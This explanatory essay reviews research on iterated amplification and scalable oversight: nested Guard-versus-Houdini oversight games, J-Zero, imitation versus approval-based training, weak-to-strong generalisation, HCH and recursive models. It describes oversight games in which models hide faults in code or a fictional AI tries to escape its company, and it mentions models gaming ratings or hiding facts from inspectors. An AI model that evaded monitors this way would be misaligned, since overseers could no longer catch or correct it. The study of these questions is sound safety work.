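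The loop also worked on more realistic tasks. Shin and colleagues trained a small language model to write chains of text-processing commands, and it reached 88% accuracy on chains of two to six commands. Its accuracy was only 46% on chains made entirely of commands that it knew individually but had never practised combining. They also found that the loop can help when a model fails too often to learn from an outside score. On chains of five string operations, the model never produced a correct answer under reinforcement learning alone, so it earned no reward. After brief training on combined labels, only 77% of which were right, it improved steadily with reinforcement learning.

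In these experiments, the researchers specified how to divide each problem. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) let the models decide how to divide it, and included open-ended tasks with no correct answer. One model sets tasks, another answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The judge learns partly from pairs of answers to the same task, one given directly and one assembled from answers to subtasks. Training treats the assembled answer as the better one without checking that it is.

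To test that assumption, Chu and colleagues asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the two. The assembled answer won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round of training, but more than half from the fourth round on, and later about 70% to 80%. Christiano and colleagues had argued that working together need not be efficient, because even a 10% improvement gives X something to learn from. A weak model can fail to achieve even that improvement, and the loop then trains it in the wrong direction. A second source of training pairs, which was more reliable early on, probably protected the judge in J-Zero.

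J-Zero also shows that a model can stop improving when its overseer doesn't improve with it. The answering model levelled off after about three rounds with a fixed judge, but improved through all ten with a judge that kept learning. However, the judge began as an existing reward model, so the system did not rely on its own judgments alone.

### How large can each step be?

In each round of the loop, an overseer trains something a little more capable than its previous assistants. Small steps should be easier to oversee than large ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that before anybody has a vastly superhuman system, they will have a merely superhuman one that can help oversee the stronger system's training. But smaller steps also mean more steps, and failures compound, as in the ten-step process described earlier. If ten independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, the chance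 that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For all ten to succeed 95% of the time, each would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out the best compromise. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating for its role, like a chess player. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

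1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with an equal rating wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one time in eleven.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues relate them to a model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assume that skill stays flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and levels off once there is nothing left to learn. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit this pattern. The lines for Guards and Houdinis can have different heights and slopes, and those heights and slopes determine how large the steps should be.

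Nested oversight is a chain of such games. A trusted Guard oversees a somewhat stronger model, which becomes the trusted Guard for the next model, and so on up to the target. The chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so its probability of success is modeled as the product of the Guards' probabilities of winning.

Suppose both lines have a slope of one, and a Guard is rated 600 points above a Houdini of the same general ability. The target is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability. In a single step, the Houdini has a 200-point advantage and the Guard wins 24% of the time. With two steps, each Guard has a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time, so both win 58% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 91% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 68% of the time, the highest rate for any number of steps. With ten steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, but the chain succeeds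 only 61% of the time.

Without the Guards' 600-point advantage, splitting the task up doesn't help. A single step would succeed about 1% of the time, and two steps about 0.8%. A long chain is worthwhile only if overseeing a model is easier than fooling an overseer of equal ability. This is the first section's question of whether checking is easier than doing, with an opponent added.

Engels and colleagues measured the lines by having language models play four games against each other. They then calculated how often nested oversight with the best number of steps would succeed against a target 400 points above the first Guard.

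| Game | The Guard's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

These are poor odds, and they get worse as the gap grows. The slopes are more encouraging for some games than for others. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, because stronger models were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked, though their faults were no harder to spot.

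I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages. The researchers played only single steps and calculated the results for chains. They also told the models to misbehave, and overseeing such a model may be quite different from overseeing one that has its own reasons to misbehave. The calculations assume that steps succeed or fail independently. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all succeed could be anywhere from 50%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together. Real steps probably depend on each other in more complicated ways, since a Guard that misses a problem may pass it on to the next Guard.

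*FormalJudge* (2026) gives some later support for the general pattern. It tested four sizes of the language model Qwen-2.5, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, as judges of deceptive behaviour by models of the same four sizes. Ordinary judges became less accurate as the model they were judging grew, and small judges did worse than large ones. But when the judge only had to extract simple facts and a logic program drew the conclusion, even the smallest judge did well at judging the largest model. This suggests larger steps are possible where somebody can write down precisely what counts as misbehaviour.

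## How does amplifying a human differ from imitating one?

Imitation is one way to train a model, and amplification changes whom the model learns from. In iterated amplification, the model X copies a person working with assistants. Together they may do far better than the person alone, so copying them need not limit X to what one person can do.

### Three targets for one model

Suppose a city wants a model that recommends where to build tram lines. A planner, who can spend one day on each recommendation, provides the training signal. The developers could train the model toward any of three targets.

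They could train the model to imitate the planner by collecting her past recommendations and having it learn to predict what she would write about a new district. This kind of training is more common than the word "imitation" suggests. Christiano pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object-recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, and translation systems copy translators.

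They could instead train it to do what she would approve of. The model writes the recommendation, she rates it, and the model learns to write whatever she rates highly. Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* describes a machine, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano offered this as an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. He argued that if Arthur were cleverer than Hugh expected, the only downside would be that some of that cleverness went unused.

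The third target is what she would do, or approve of, if she had assistants. One assistant forecasts how many people would ride each line, another estimates the price of the land, and another looks for mistakes in their work. She still has only one day, but her answer can draw on more work than she could do alone in months.

Christiano rejects the first two targets as definitions of good behaviour because he wants AI systems to improve on both human abilities and human judgement. A perfect copy of the planner would recommend the same lines and make the same mistakes, but faster and more cheaply. A model that aims for her approval could find a line she had never thought of, but it would gain no approval by fixing a mistake she can't see. If a forecast counts the same passengers twice and she doesn't notice, she will rate the line more highly. She might notice the error if she had assistants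 to help her check the forecast.

### When a model can't copy

Christiano took plain imitation seriously before rejecting it. His essay *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its great attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't try to take over the world unless the user would. One obvious objection is that people are bad at some tasks, such as controlling a robot by hand. Christiano's answer was already a form of amplification, in which the person uses one AI system for the basic movements and a second system learns to copy the person and the first system working together.

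A more serious problem is that a real machine can't copy a person exactly, and its best approximation may be useless. In one example, a person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds, but the pile collapses 5% of the time. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, though it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. If it always stacks the blocks successfully, it never matches the person because it is too slow, whereas if it always fails, it matches 5% of the time. Training that rewards only a match would therefore teach the robot to fail every time.

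A more refined measure gives the same result. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how likely the robot and the person are to do each thing that the robot does:

D = Σ r(b) × log(r(b)/h(b)),

where r(b) and h(b) are the probabilities that the robot and the person show behaviour b. For a robot that always fails, D is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. For a robot that ever stacks slowly, D is infinite, because the person never does that and h(b) is zero. The measure therefore rules out the one behaviour the user wants, which is to stack the blocks slowly and successfully.

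Christiano's fallback was to have the machine maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. He also proposed a game in which Hugh, a person, does the task, Arthur, a machine, tries to pass for Hugh, and Eva, another learning system, guesses which of them produced each attempt. Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, as long as he still completes the task, so he would slow down and take ten seconds over the blocks. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the scheme with a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, in which a classifier also learns to tell an expert from the machine's attempts so far. Arthur can learn only what he and Hugh can both do in ways that Eva can't tell apart. For example, if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur never learns to move.

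### Copying the group or pleasing it

Christiano later explained that he wrote *Against mimicry* mostly with amplified systems in mind. Amplification needs a way to turn the planner's slow work with her assistants into a fast model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two ways to do this. Imitative amplification trains X to match the recommendation that the planner writes with her copies of X, as the 2018 experiments did. In approval-based amplification, X writes the recommendation, the planner and her copies of X rate it, and X learns to write recommendations that they rate more highly.

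| | The planner alone | The planner with copies of X |
|---|---|---|
| X learns to match the recommendation | Imitation | Imitative amplification |
| X learns to earn a high rating | Approval | Approval-based amplification |

The difference is clearest with unlimited data, computing power and training time. With imitation, X would then behave exactly like the group it learned from, which consists of a person and more copies of X. If we replace each copy with the group it imitates, and repeat this without end, only people remain, in the endless tree of consultations known as HCH. Whether the result is safe depends on who those people are and how they behave.

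When models are trained for approval, the same replacement leaves a model at every level, each trained to win the approval of a person who consults the next model down. The planner would be taking advice on what to approve from assistants that had themselves learned to win approval. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee anything about such a tree, because the models might game the ratings. X might also become more likely to hide facts from the people inspecting it.

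Approval also has advantages. If people recognise good ideas more easily than they produce them, X could propose a tram line that no planner would have thought of, however many assistants she had. Ratings may also make training more efficient, although Hubinger notes that a powerful language model could measure the distance between two answers well enough to give imitation a rich signal too. But if X proposed a persuasive bad idea whose flaws took years to appear, approval-based amplification would look like the better method until they did.

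The two methods can coincide. Suppose the planner works out what she would recommend before she sees X's answer, then rates X's answer by how close it is to her own. X can maximise her approval only by copying her, and the limit is HCH again. The danger comes from letting X's answer influence the standard by which she rates it, not from the rating itself.

Christiano has also suggested a compromise, in which X trains on the group's approval but is penalized for behaving too differently from an imitation of the group. He thought this would be tricky but might help. It would still need an overseer that is hard to fool.

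### Can a copy beat the people it copies?

Even without assistants, imitation doesn't always stop at human level, because a model usually copies many people at once. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in records of online chess games. The models were given only the moves in written notation, not the board or the rules. One learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. Against the chess program Stockfish, the first two both reached a rating of about 1500, but the third didn't surpass its players.

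The result depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model makes each move as often as it expects the players to make it. Near zero, it nearly always makes the move it considers most likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model can't beat its best demonstrator at temperature 1. If fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that player i makes move y in position x, a model that learns perfectly from k players has

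f(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y|x).

At temperature 1, the average reward of a model that imitates a group of players is the average of the players' rewards, which can't exceed the best of them. At a temperature near zero, the model in effect takes a vote among the players and picks the most popular move. Suppose 40% of the players find the best move in some position, while the rest split evenly among a dozen blunders. The model then finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and almost every time near zero.

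Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious mistake.

According to the researchers, one model failed to improve because stronger players' moves vary less. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. In common positions, the variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose. The researchers caution that they have shown only that a model can remove errors, and that they have no evidence it can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

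A vote also makes shared errors worse. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, a model at temperature 1 falls into it 60% of the time, but a model at a temperature near zero almost always does. The same would happen to a model that copied a thousand planners who had all learned the same faulty way to forecast passengers.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for ways around this. They trained language models on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world, so the models couldn't already know the facts. When 100 experts each knew a fifth of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The researchers call this "skill denoising", and it removes errors in the same way as in chess.

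Real people who don't know a subject often share their misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge. A model can still do well by "skill selection", provided that people write mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, it can beat both only if

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r(x) is the quality of an expert's answers to question x, and g is the probability that a training example about x came from that expert. In other words, the expert who is better on a question must tend to be the one who wrote about it. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, models came close to perfect accuracy, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The condition is harder to meet for trams. Traffic engineers write about traffic, but so does everybody who has sat in it.

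"Skill generalisation" means answering a question that no expert could answer alone. For example, one expert knows who founded a company, and another knows where that founder was born. A model that learned from both might say where the company's founder was born. A model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it was right more than 60% of the time. This turns one hard question into two easy ones, much as the person in the salt and sugar example did. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

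### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A model can also outdo its supervisor because it knew more to begin with. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which they first released in 2023, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The small model learned a task from correct labels, then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. A much larger model, the student, trained on these flawed labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

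PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered a median of about 25% of the gap when trained by the smallest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when training also reinforced the student's confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing when trained by the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when trained by supervisors closer to their own size. Using a series of increasingly large models, each supervising the next, helped with chess but not much with the other tasks.

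Students recovered the least when predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people would prefer, usually only about 10%. This task matters more for oversight than the chess puzzles do, because such predictions provide the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the student has already learned much of what it needs for the task from its earlier training on text, and the labels mainly bring that knowledge out. The student therefore does better than its supervisor only where it doesn't copy the supervisor's answers. Students did some copying, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less.

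People may be worse supervisors than small models because their errors may be easier to copy. Future models will have trained on so much human writing that they will probably be very good at predicting what people think. The language tasks may also have been too easy, because the large models had probably seen similar questions and answers in their training text, while nobody will have posted answers to problems that are beyond people. Burns and colleagues raise both concerns and partly address the one about training text with an experiment on image models that had learned without labels, in which students still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap.

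Later work has paid more attention to supervisors whose mistakes follow a pattern. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies cases where the data has systematic biases too. For example, a weak model might judge X-rays partly by which hospital took them. More labels from it wouldn't average the error away, because the error recurs in every image from that hospital. The paper proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. That should help as long as the student's confidence doesn't also depend on the hospital.

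Another approach is to rely on supervisors selectively. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors and adjusts how much each one counts as the student trains. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confident wrong labels on unfamiliar data can destabilise learning. It uses the weak model's internal activations to estimate when its labels are reliable.

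*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) recommends choosing a weak supervisor by what the student inherits from it, which may not mean choosing the most accurate one. Suppose one supervisor is wrong on 20% of questions at random, while another is wrong on only 10%, but always because it prefers the longer of two answers. The student can average out the first supervisor's random errors, but it may well learn from the second that longer answers are better.

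These remedies all need something that disagrees with the supervisor, such as another supervisor or the student's own knowledge. If people share a mistake and have repeated it in everything they have written, there may be no such disagreement. Amplification might help here, because the planner can send an assistant to count passengers at a tram stop instead of asking what other planners believe, but she would first have to suspect that the forecast is wrong.

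### The case for an exact copy

The safety case for imitation requires an exact copy, whereas weak-to-strong generalisation requires a student that doesn't copy its supervisor's mistakes. An exact imitation of a person has the same aims as that person, so anyone who would trust her with a decision can trust the copy with it. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky calls the safety argument for exact imitation the central interesting idea in capability amplification. A system that maximises her approval offers no such assurance, because it could please her without sharing her aims.

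Yudkowsky explains the advantage with what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's cube, which is X. Anyone can run the program and see that it solves cubes, but it is much harder to establish that it does nothing else. In his example, the program also manipulates the computer's memory to emit mobile-phone signals. Developers can easily write a score that rewards X, but not one that rewards X and excludes every other behavior.

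A team that doesn't care about Y can train on the score for X, while a careful team has to solve a new problem first. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to the development of a safe system. An exact copy of an honest programmer would avoid the problem because, like her, it wouldn't hide a transmitter in the program.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation more generally. They argue that a powerful algorithm trained to be indistinguishable from people has a safe target, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to show that every step leading to it is plausible. They also reject six arguments that such a system could cause human extinction.

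One of the six, which Krueger made in 2019, concerns planning. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that because people plan before they decide, a model that imitates their decisions well has probably learned to plan too. Krueger worries that superhuman planning may be simpler to describe than human planning with its quirks, and that training may favour the simpler process. The model would then match people on familiar decisions but might very competently pursue something else on unfamiliar ones. Krueger also grants that an imitator's mistakes may be relatively harmless. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the mistakes would look like, and a test on ordinary decisions might not reveal much about that.

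### Is a near copy good enough?

Yudkowsky admired the idea of exact imitation but thought it would be extremely hard, harder in general than doing better than the original. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from his. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An imitator needs all the abilities of the thing it imitates as well as its own, so an AI system that could imitate a person exactly would probably be smarter than any person on Earth. Developers would have to make this very powerful system imitate faithfully before they could use imitation to make anything safe.

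According to Yudkowsky, Christiano once suggested training a million different predictors so that at least one would be faithful. The developers would compare the predictions and consult a real person where they differed. Yudkowsky estimated that removing one bad predictor could take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. But he agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom the method. By then he was pessimistic about this approach and preferred others.

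If exact imitation is out of reach, Yudkowsky thinks that how much of the guarantee a near copy keeps depends on what "near" means. If the copy behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, Yudkowsky would still trust it not to hide transmitters in Rubik's cube programs. If its outputs were only numerically close to Christiano's, the guarantee would disappear quickly, because a clever adversary can do harm with very small changes. If people just couldn't tell the copy from Christiano, there would be no protection against any Y that people can't detect, which leaves "an enormous amount of lethal territory".

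Iterated amplification adds another difficulty, because X imitates a group that already contains imitations. Yudkowsky said he would start to take a practical interest in the proposal if, among other things, imperfect copies of people reliably preserved those people's goodness, and imperfect copies of groups of those copies did too.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible but said he doesn't rely on it. He thinks the danger comes from a system optimising for something harmful, which an imperfect copy need not do. Such a copy might make many mistakes and be of little use, but it wouldn't be looking for somewhere to hide a transmitter. To keep X from optimising for harm, he wants a smarter, amplified overseer with some insight into X's reasoning, which he calls informed oversight, and methods for finding situations where X is likely to behave badly. He thought both were hard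 problems and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

Relying on this reply means giving up the simplest argument for imitation, which is that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would need no such inspection. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't fully replace it, because they defend models meant to be indistinguishable from people. Once the copies of X start to contribute, imitative amplification trains X to be indistinguishable from a person who relies on those copies, and that target is only as safe as the person and the copies together.

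## What can many limited workers achieve together in principle?

A group of workers may never be able to do some tasks, no matter how many workers it has or how often its developers repeat the amplification. This could be true even if every worker were a perfect copy of an honest person and the group had unlimited money. Christiano wanted a precise way to describe such a limit, because developers would need another method to obtain any policy beyond it.

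### Reachable policies

Start with 𝒜, the class of policies that developers can run cheaply, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can do. If A belongs to 𝒜, its amplification A⁺ usually doesn't, because A⁺ may need a day of work and thousands of calls to A. Before they can amplify again, the developers need a policy inside 𝒜 that A⁺ can match or beat. A policy C is reachable from A if a chain of policies in 𝒜 leads from one to the other,

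A = B₀, B₁, B₂, …, Bₖ = C,

with Bᵢ⁺ ⪰ Bᵢ₊₁ at every link.

Christiano originally required each policy in the chain to be no better than the amplification of the one before. Shah suggested in his comment that the amplification of each policy should be at least as good as the next policy, which is the condition given here. The two conditions differ because some policies can't be ranked against each other. Suppose one policy is a lawyer who knows only law and another is a chemist who knows only chemistry. The lawyer is no better than the chemist, but the chemist isn't at least as good as the lawyer. Christiano's original condition would therefore allow a chain to go from a group of chemists to a lawyer that the group could not produce.

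A simpler definition would call C reachable if amplifying A repeatedly eventually matches C. Shah noted that under this definition, B might be reachable from A, and C from B, without C being reachable from A. This can happen because a better assistant doesn't always make a better group. A planner might get further with an assistant that shows its rough working than with one that gives polished conclusions, even if people preferred the conclusions in every case they thought to compare. Reachability establishes only that a path exists. Another commenter concluded that it isn't very useful without a way to choose which of the weaker policies to amplify next, and doubted that anyone could find one.

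An obstruction divides 𝒜 into a lower part 𝓛 and an upper part 𝓗 such that no policy in 𝓛, once amplified, is at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. No chain can therefore cross from 𝓛 to 𝓗. If any policy is unreachable, there is an obstruction in which 𝓛 contains the starting policy and everything reachable from it, and 𝓗 contains everything else. If amplifying a policy in 𝓛 produced something at least as good as a policy in 𝓗, one more link would reach the policy in 𝓗, so it would belong in 𝓛.

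Christiano wanted researchers to look both for obstructions and for amplification procedures that overcome them, until the two lines of work met. Ideally, amplification could reach every policy in 𝒜 starting from ∅, the policy that does nothing.

### A function locked in one head

Christiano gives an artificial example of an obstruction, with a short proof. In it, a person's brain holds a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, as if by a coin toss for each. The only way to learn the value for a string is to read it to her, one bit per second, and wait for her answer. The amplification procedure lasts N seconds, so N is 86,400 if the limit is one day.

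Let 𝓛 be the set of all policies that one could run with a lookup service for f that accepts strings of up to N bits. The trivial policy ∅ is in 𝓛 because it needs no lookups. Amplifying any policy A in 𝓛 gives A⁺, which consists of the person and copies of A. The lookup service is enough to run the copies. The person can hear at most N bits before time runs out, so she can reveal nothing that the service couldn't. The service is therefore also enough to run A⁺.

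However, the service can't supply the value of f for a string of N + 1 bits, and because f is random, knowing its values for shorter strings doesn't help. Any policy that depends on that value is in 𝓗, and no number of rounds will reach it. Extra copies of the person don't help either, because each copy would have to hear the whole string from the beginning.

How much this matters depends on what f contains. If f holds only random bits, any other random bits would do as well. If it holds facts about what the person values, she might need far more than a day to work them out. Christiano thought developers could accept this, because a policy could still understand that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control and don't want to fall behind their competitors, and it could learn the rest later. One commenter replied that a poor understanding of "terrible" is what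 goes wrong in stories about genies, and that machines may act too fast for formal control to help. Christiano's worst case is that f holds knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a policy without f might then lose out to one that has it.

Real skills can resemble f. In the discussion under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano credits Wei Dai with pointing out that a person may learn a task so thoroughly that the skill is stored in her brain's connections. She can then use it only on the kind of input she learned from. A radiologist who spots a tumour at a glance may be unable to spot it from the descriptions of a hundred colleagues who each see one square centimetre of the scan.

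Christiano accepts that a group could recover such a skill only by relearning it from scratch. He doesn't count this as a failure, since nobody expected amplification to produce knowledge of the world without any contact with it. He wants to know whether enough people who had never trained on the task could work out how to turn the data into good decisions.

### Where repeated amplification leads

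Let H be a person together with all her tools except A. An amplification procedure then uses only H and A. The first round starts from nothing, so its result, ∅⁺, uses only H. The second round's result, ∅⁺⁺, uses H and ∅⁺, but replacing ∅⁺ with the procedure that produced it leaves only H. The same substitution works for every later round.

Under some technical assumptions, Christiano argues, this sequence settles on a policy Ω that a further round leaves unchanged, so that Ω⁺ = Ω. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. Ω is very similar to HCH, which is short for "humans consulting HCH". The answer HCH gives to a question is whatever H would answer if she could put questions of her own to HCH:

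HCH = Amplify^H(HCH).

The definition of HCH refers to itself, as the abbreviation does. Nobody could run HCH, because the tree of consultations has no end, but it can be defined in one line once H is given.

HCH is useful mainly as an upper limit on what amplification can achieve. If Ω can't do something, no number of rounds will produce a policy that can. A critic can therefore ignore training, time and cost, and ask only whether unlimited copies of one person could organise themselves to do a given task. Finding an amplification procedure that can do the task requires finding a way to organise them. The limit depends on the person and on how long each copy gets to think.

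### A textbook nobody understands

Christiano's own hard case is writing a very good textbook on general relativity. Each copy of H lives for one day, and H has never encountered calculus. The natural way to write the book requires at least one copy to understand the theory, but there may be no way to teach it to her in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, and copies who don't understand the theory would have to write sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano admitted that this sounded like a hard problem.

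In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky's workers also last one day, but they have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks, rather than write a book. They start out knowing arithmetic and are bright enough to learn algebra by the evening. Training lowers a network's error by following the slope of the error downhill, and it can be faster if it also accounts for how the slope changes (the curvature). But for a network with a million adjustable numbers, the full table of curvatures (the Hessian) has a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods use the curvature without building the full table.

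Yudkowsky admits that Hessian-free optimisation is out of date. He chose it because it has no obvious everyday analogy. Acceleration gives people a feel for a second derivative, but he didn't think any analogy could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone to use it in a design. Even if one existed, somebody who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

He also ruled out having the workers simply operate a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, that runs an AI system they don't understand. In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described people who live for a day and pass around the phone numbers of other workers, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. He objected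 partly on safety grounds, since workers who can't follow a calculation can't tell what it is for. He also wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

### Computing without understanding

These examples combine two separate questions, whether the group can compute something and whether anyone in it understands what they are computing. Suppose the group needs the derivative of x²(3x + 1), and each worker has a card of rules. One worker uses the card to turn x² into 2x, another turns 3x + 1 into 3, and a third uses the card's rule for products to get 2x(3x + 1) + 3x², or 9x² + 2x. The answer is right even though none of the three needs to know that a derivative is a slope, but someone who knew calculus had to write the card.

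Christiano relies on the first half of this example. He claims that a group can distribute any knowledge that can be written formally, because workers can pass the formal pieces around. A worker might receive a theory as "whatever satisfies both A and B", with one colleague responsible for A and another for B. In his view, intuition mostly leads people to the same conclusions as formal rules, but faster, and amplification doesn't need to be fast.

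Inventing the card is harder. Christiano suggests that a group could imitate a stroke of insight by brute force, with some workers proposing a vast number of ideas and others evaluating them. The group must then reliably recognise a good idea, which may not be much easier than finding one. Such a large search could also turn up a bad idea that fools the evaluators.

Another commenter feared that HCH couldn't build on new discoveries unless its members became "human transistors", each performing a step that means nothing to them. Someone replied by asking whether 100,000 scientists, thinking for a week each in succession, really couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. The commenter conceded that they probably could, but thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each would not match one scientist with a week, even though the ten million would have about 190 years in total.

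The difference comes from how much time each worker has left after learning what earlier workers found. A scientist with a week who needs two days to catch up still has five days for new work, but a scientist with ten minutes can't make any progress if catching up takes eleven, and adding more such scientists doesn't change this. Catching up also takes longer as discoveries accumulate. Another commenter could easily imagine a problem on which each scientist spent the whole week reading, with no time left for new work.

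Christiano's approach spreads the state of the work over many people so that nobody has to catch up. The same commenter thought this would fail when different lines of work inform one another, as when a player learns something from one branch of a game that changes how she judges another. Christiano replied that a worker on one branch could have the whole other branch worked out again as a subquestion. A literal group would repeat a huge amount of work this way, but during training the model has already learned to answer the subquestions, so only a few of the workers have to run.

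### What recursion can compute

Computer scientists can work out exactly how much a group gains by dividing its work if each worker follows fixed rules. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study a language model with two tools. With "call", the model sets its current text aside and opens a blank context for a subproblem. With "return", it deletes that context and passes only the answer back to the context that made the call. A subproblem can have its own subproblems, so the contexts form a stack, and the model reads only the top one.

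The stack's global space is the total length of all its contexts, and its local space is the length of the longest. If the stack holds contexts of 300, 120 and 50 tokens, its global space is 470 tokens and its local space is 300. Local space corresponds to what one worker can hold in mind. The other contexts can stay in storage until the model needs them again.

The main theorem concerns local space. For an input of length n and any S(n) that is at least n,

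TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞).

Here O(S) means at most some constant times S. The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S. The right side is the set of such problems that a recursive model can solve with local space of order S, if nothing limits the depth of the stack or the number of tokens it generates. Yang and colleagues compare this with simpler arrangements.

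| Arrangement | What active context of order S is enough for |
|---|---|
| One growing transcript | Computations of about S steps (and none beyond roughly S²) |
| One context with periodic summaries, or a fixed number of levels of calls | Computations that need about S units of memory |
| Unlimited levels of calls | Computations of up to 2^O(S) steps |

Systems that allow only two or three levels of calls, like those run on GPT-5, belong in the middle row. In principle, they can do no more than a single model that keeps good notes. The large gain requires the depth of calls to grow with the problem.

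More elaborate systems, with several models and rules for coordinating them, gain nothing further in principle. Yang and colleagues prove that they can't exceed exponential time either, as long as none of their component models and tools does so alone. This is roughly because the number of different contexts of length S is exponential in S, so one could list them all and work out the answer to each. By the same reasoning, a version of HCH would have a similar limit if its members always answered in the same way, exchanged only short messages and shared no memory.

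### How the proof works

A Turing machine has a long tape divided into cells, each of which holds one symbol. A head reads one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine, by a fixed table of rules, what the head writes, where it moves and which state comes next. Any ordinary computation can take this form, but the tape may be far too long for a small worker to read.

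Yang and colleagues get around this by having the workers reconstruct whatever piece of the tape they need from questions about earlier steps, instead of writing the tape down. Suppose a worker has to find the symbol in cell 5 after nine steps. She asks where the head was after eight. If it was at cell 3, cell 5 can't have changed, so she asks what cell 5 held after eight steps and passes the answer on. If the head was at cell 5, she asks what state the machine was in and which symbol it was reading, looks up the rule and replies with the symbol it writes. Each question leads to questions about the step before, until the workers reach the start, where the answer is part of the input.

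A worker's page therefore holds only the input, a step number, a cell number and a few short replies. The gain is exponential because S binary digits are enough to number 2^S steps. Forty digits, for example, are enough for a trillion steps.

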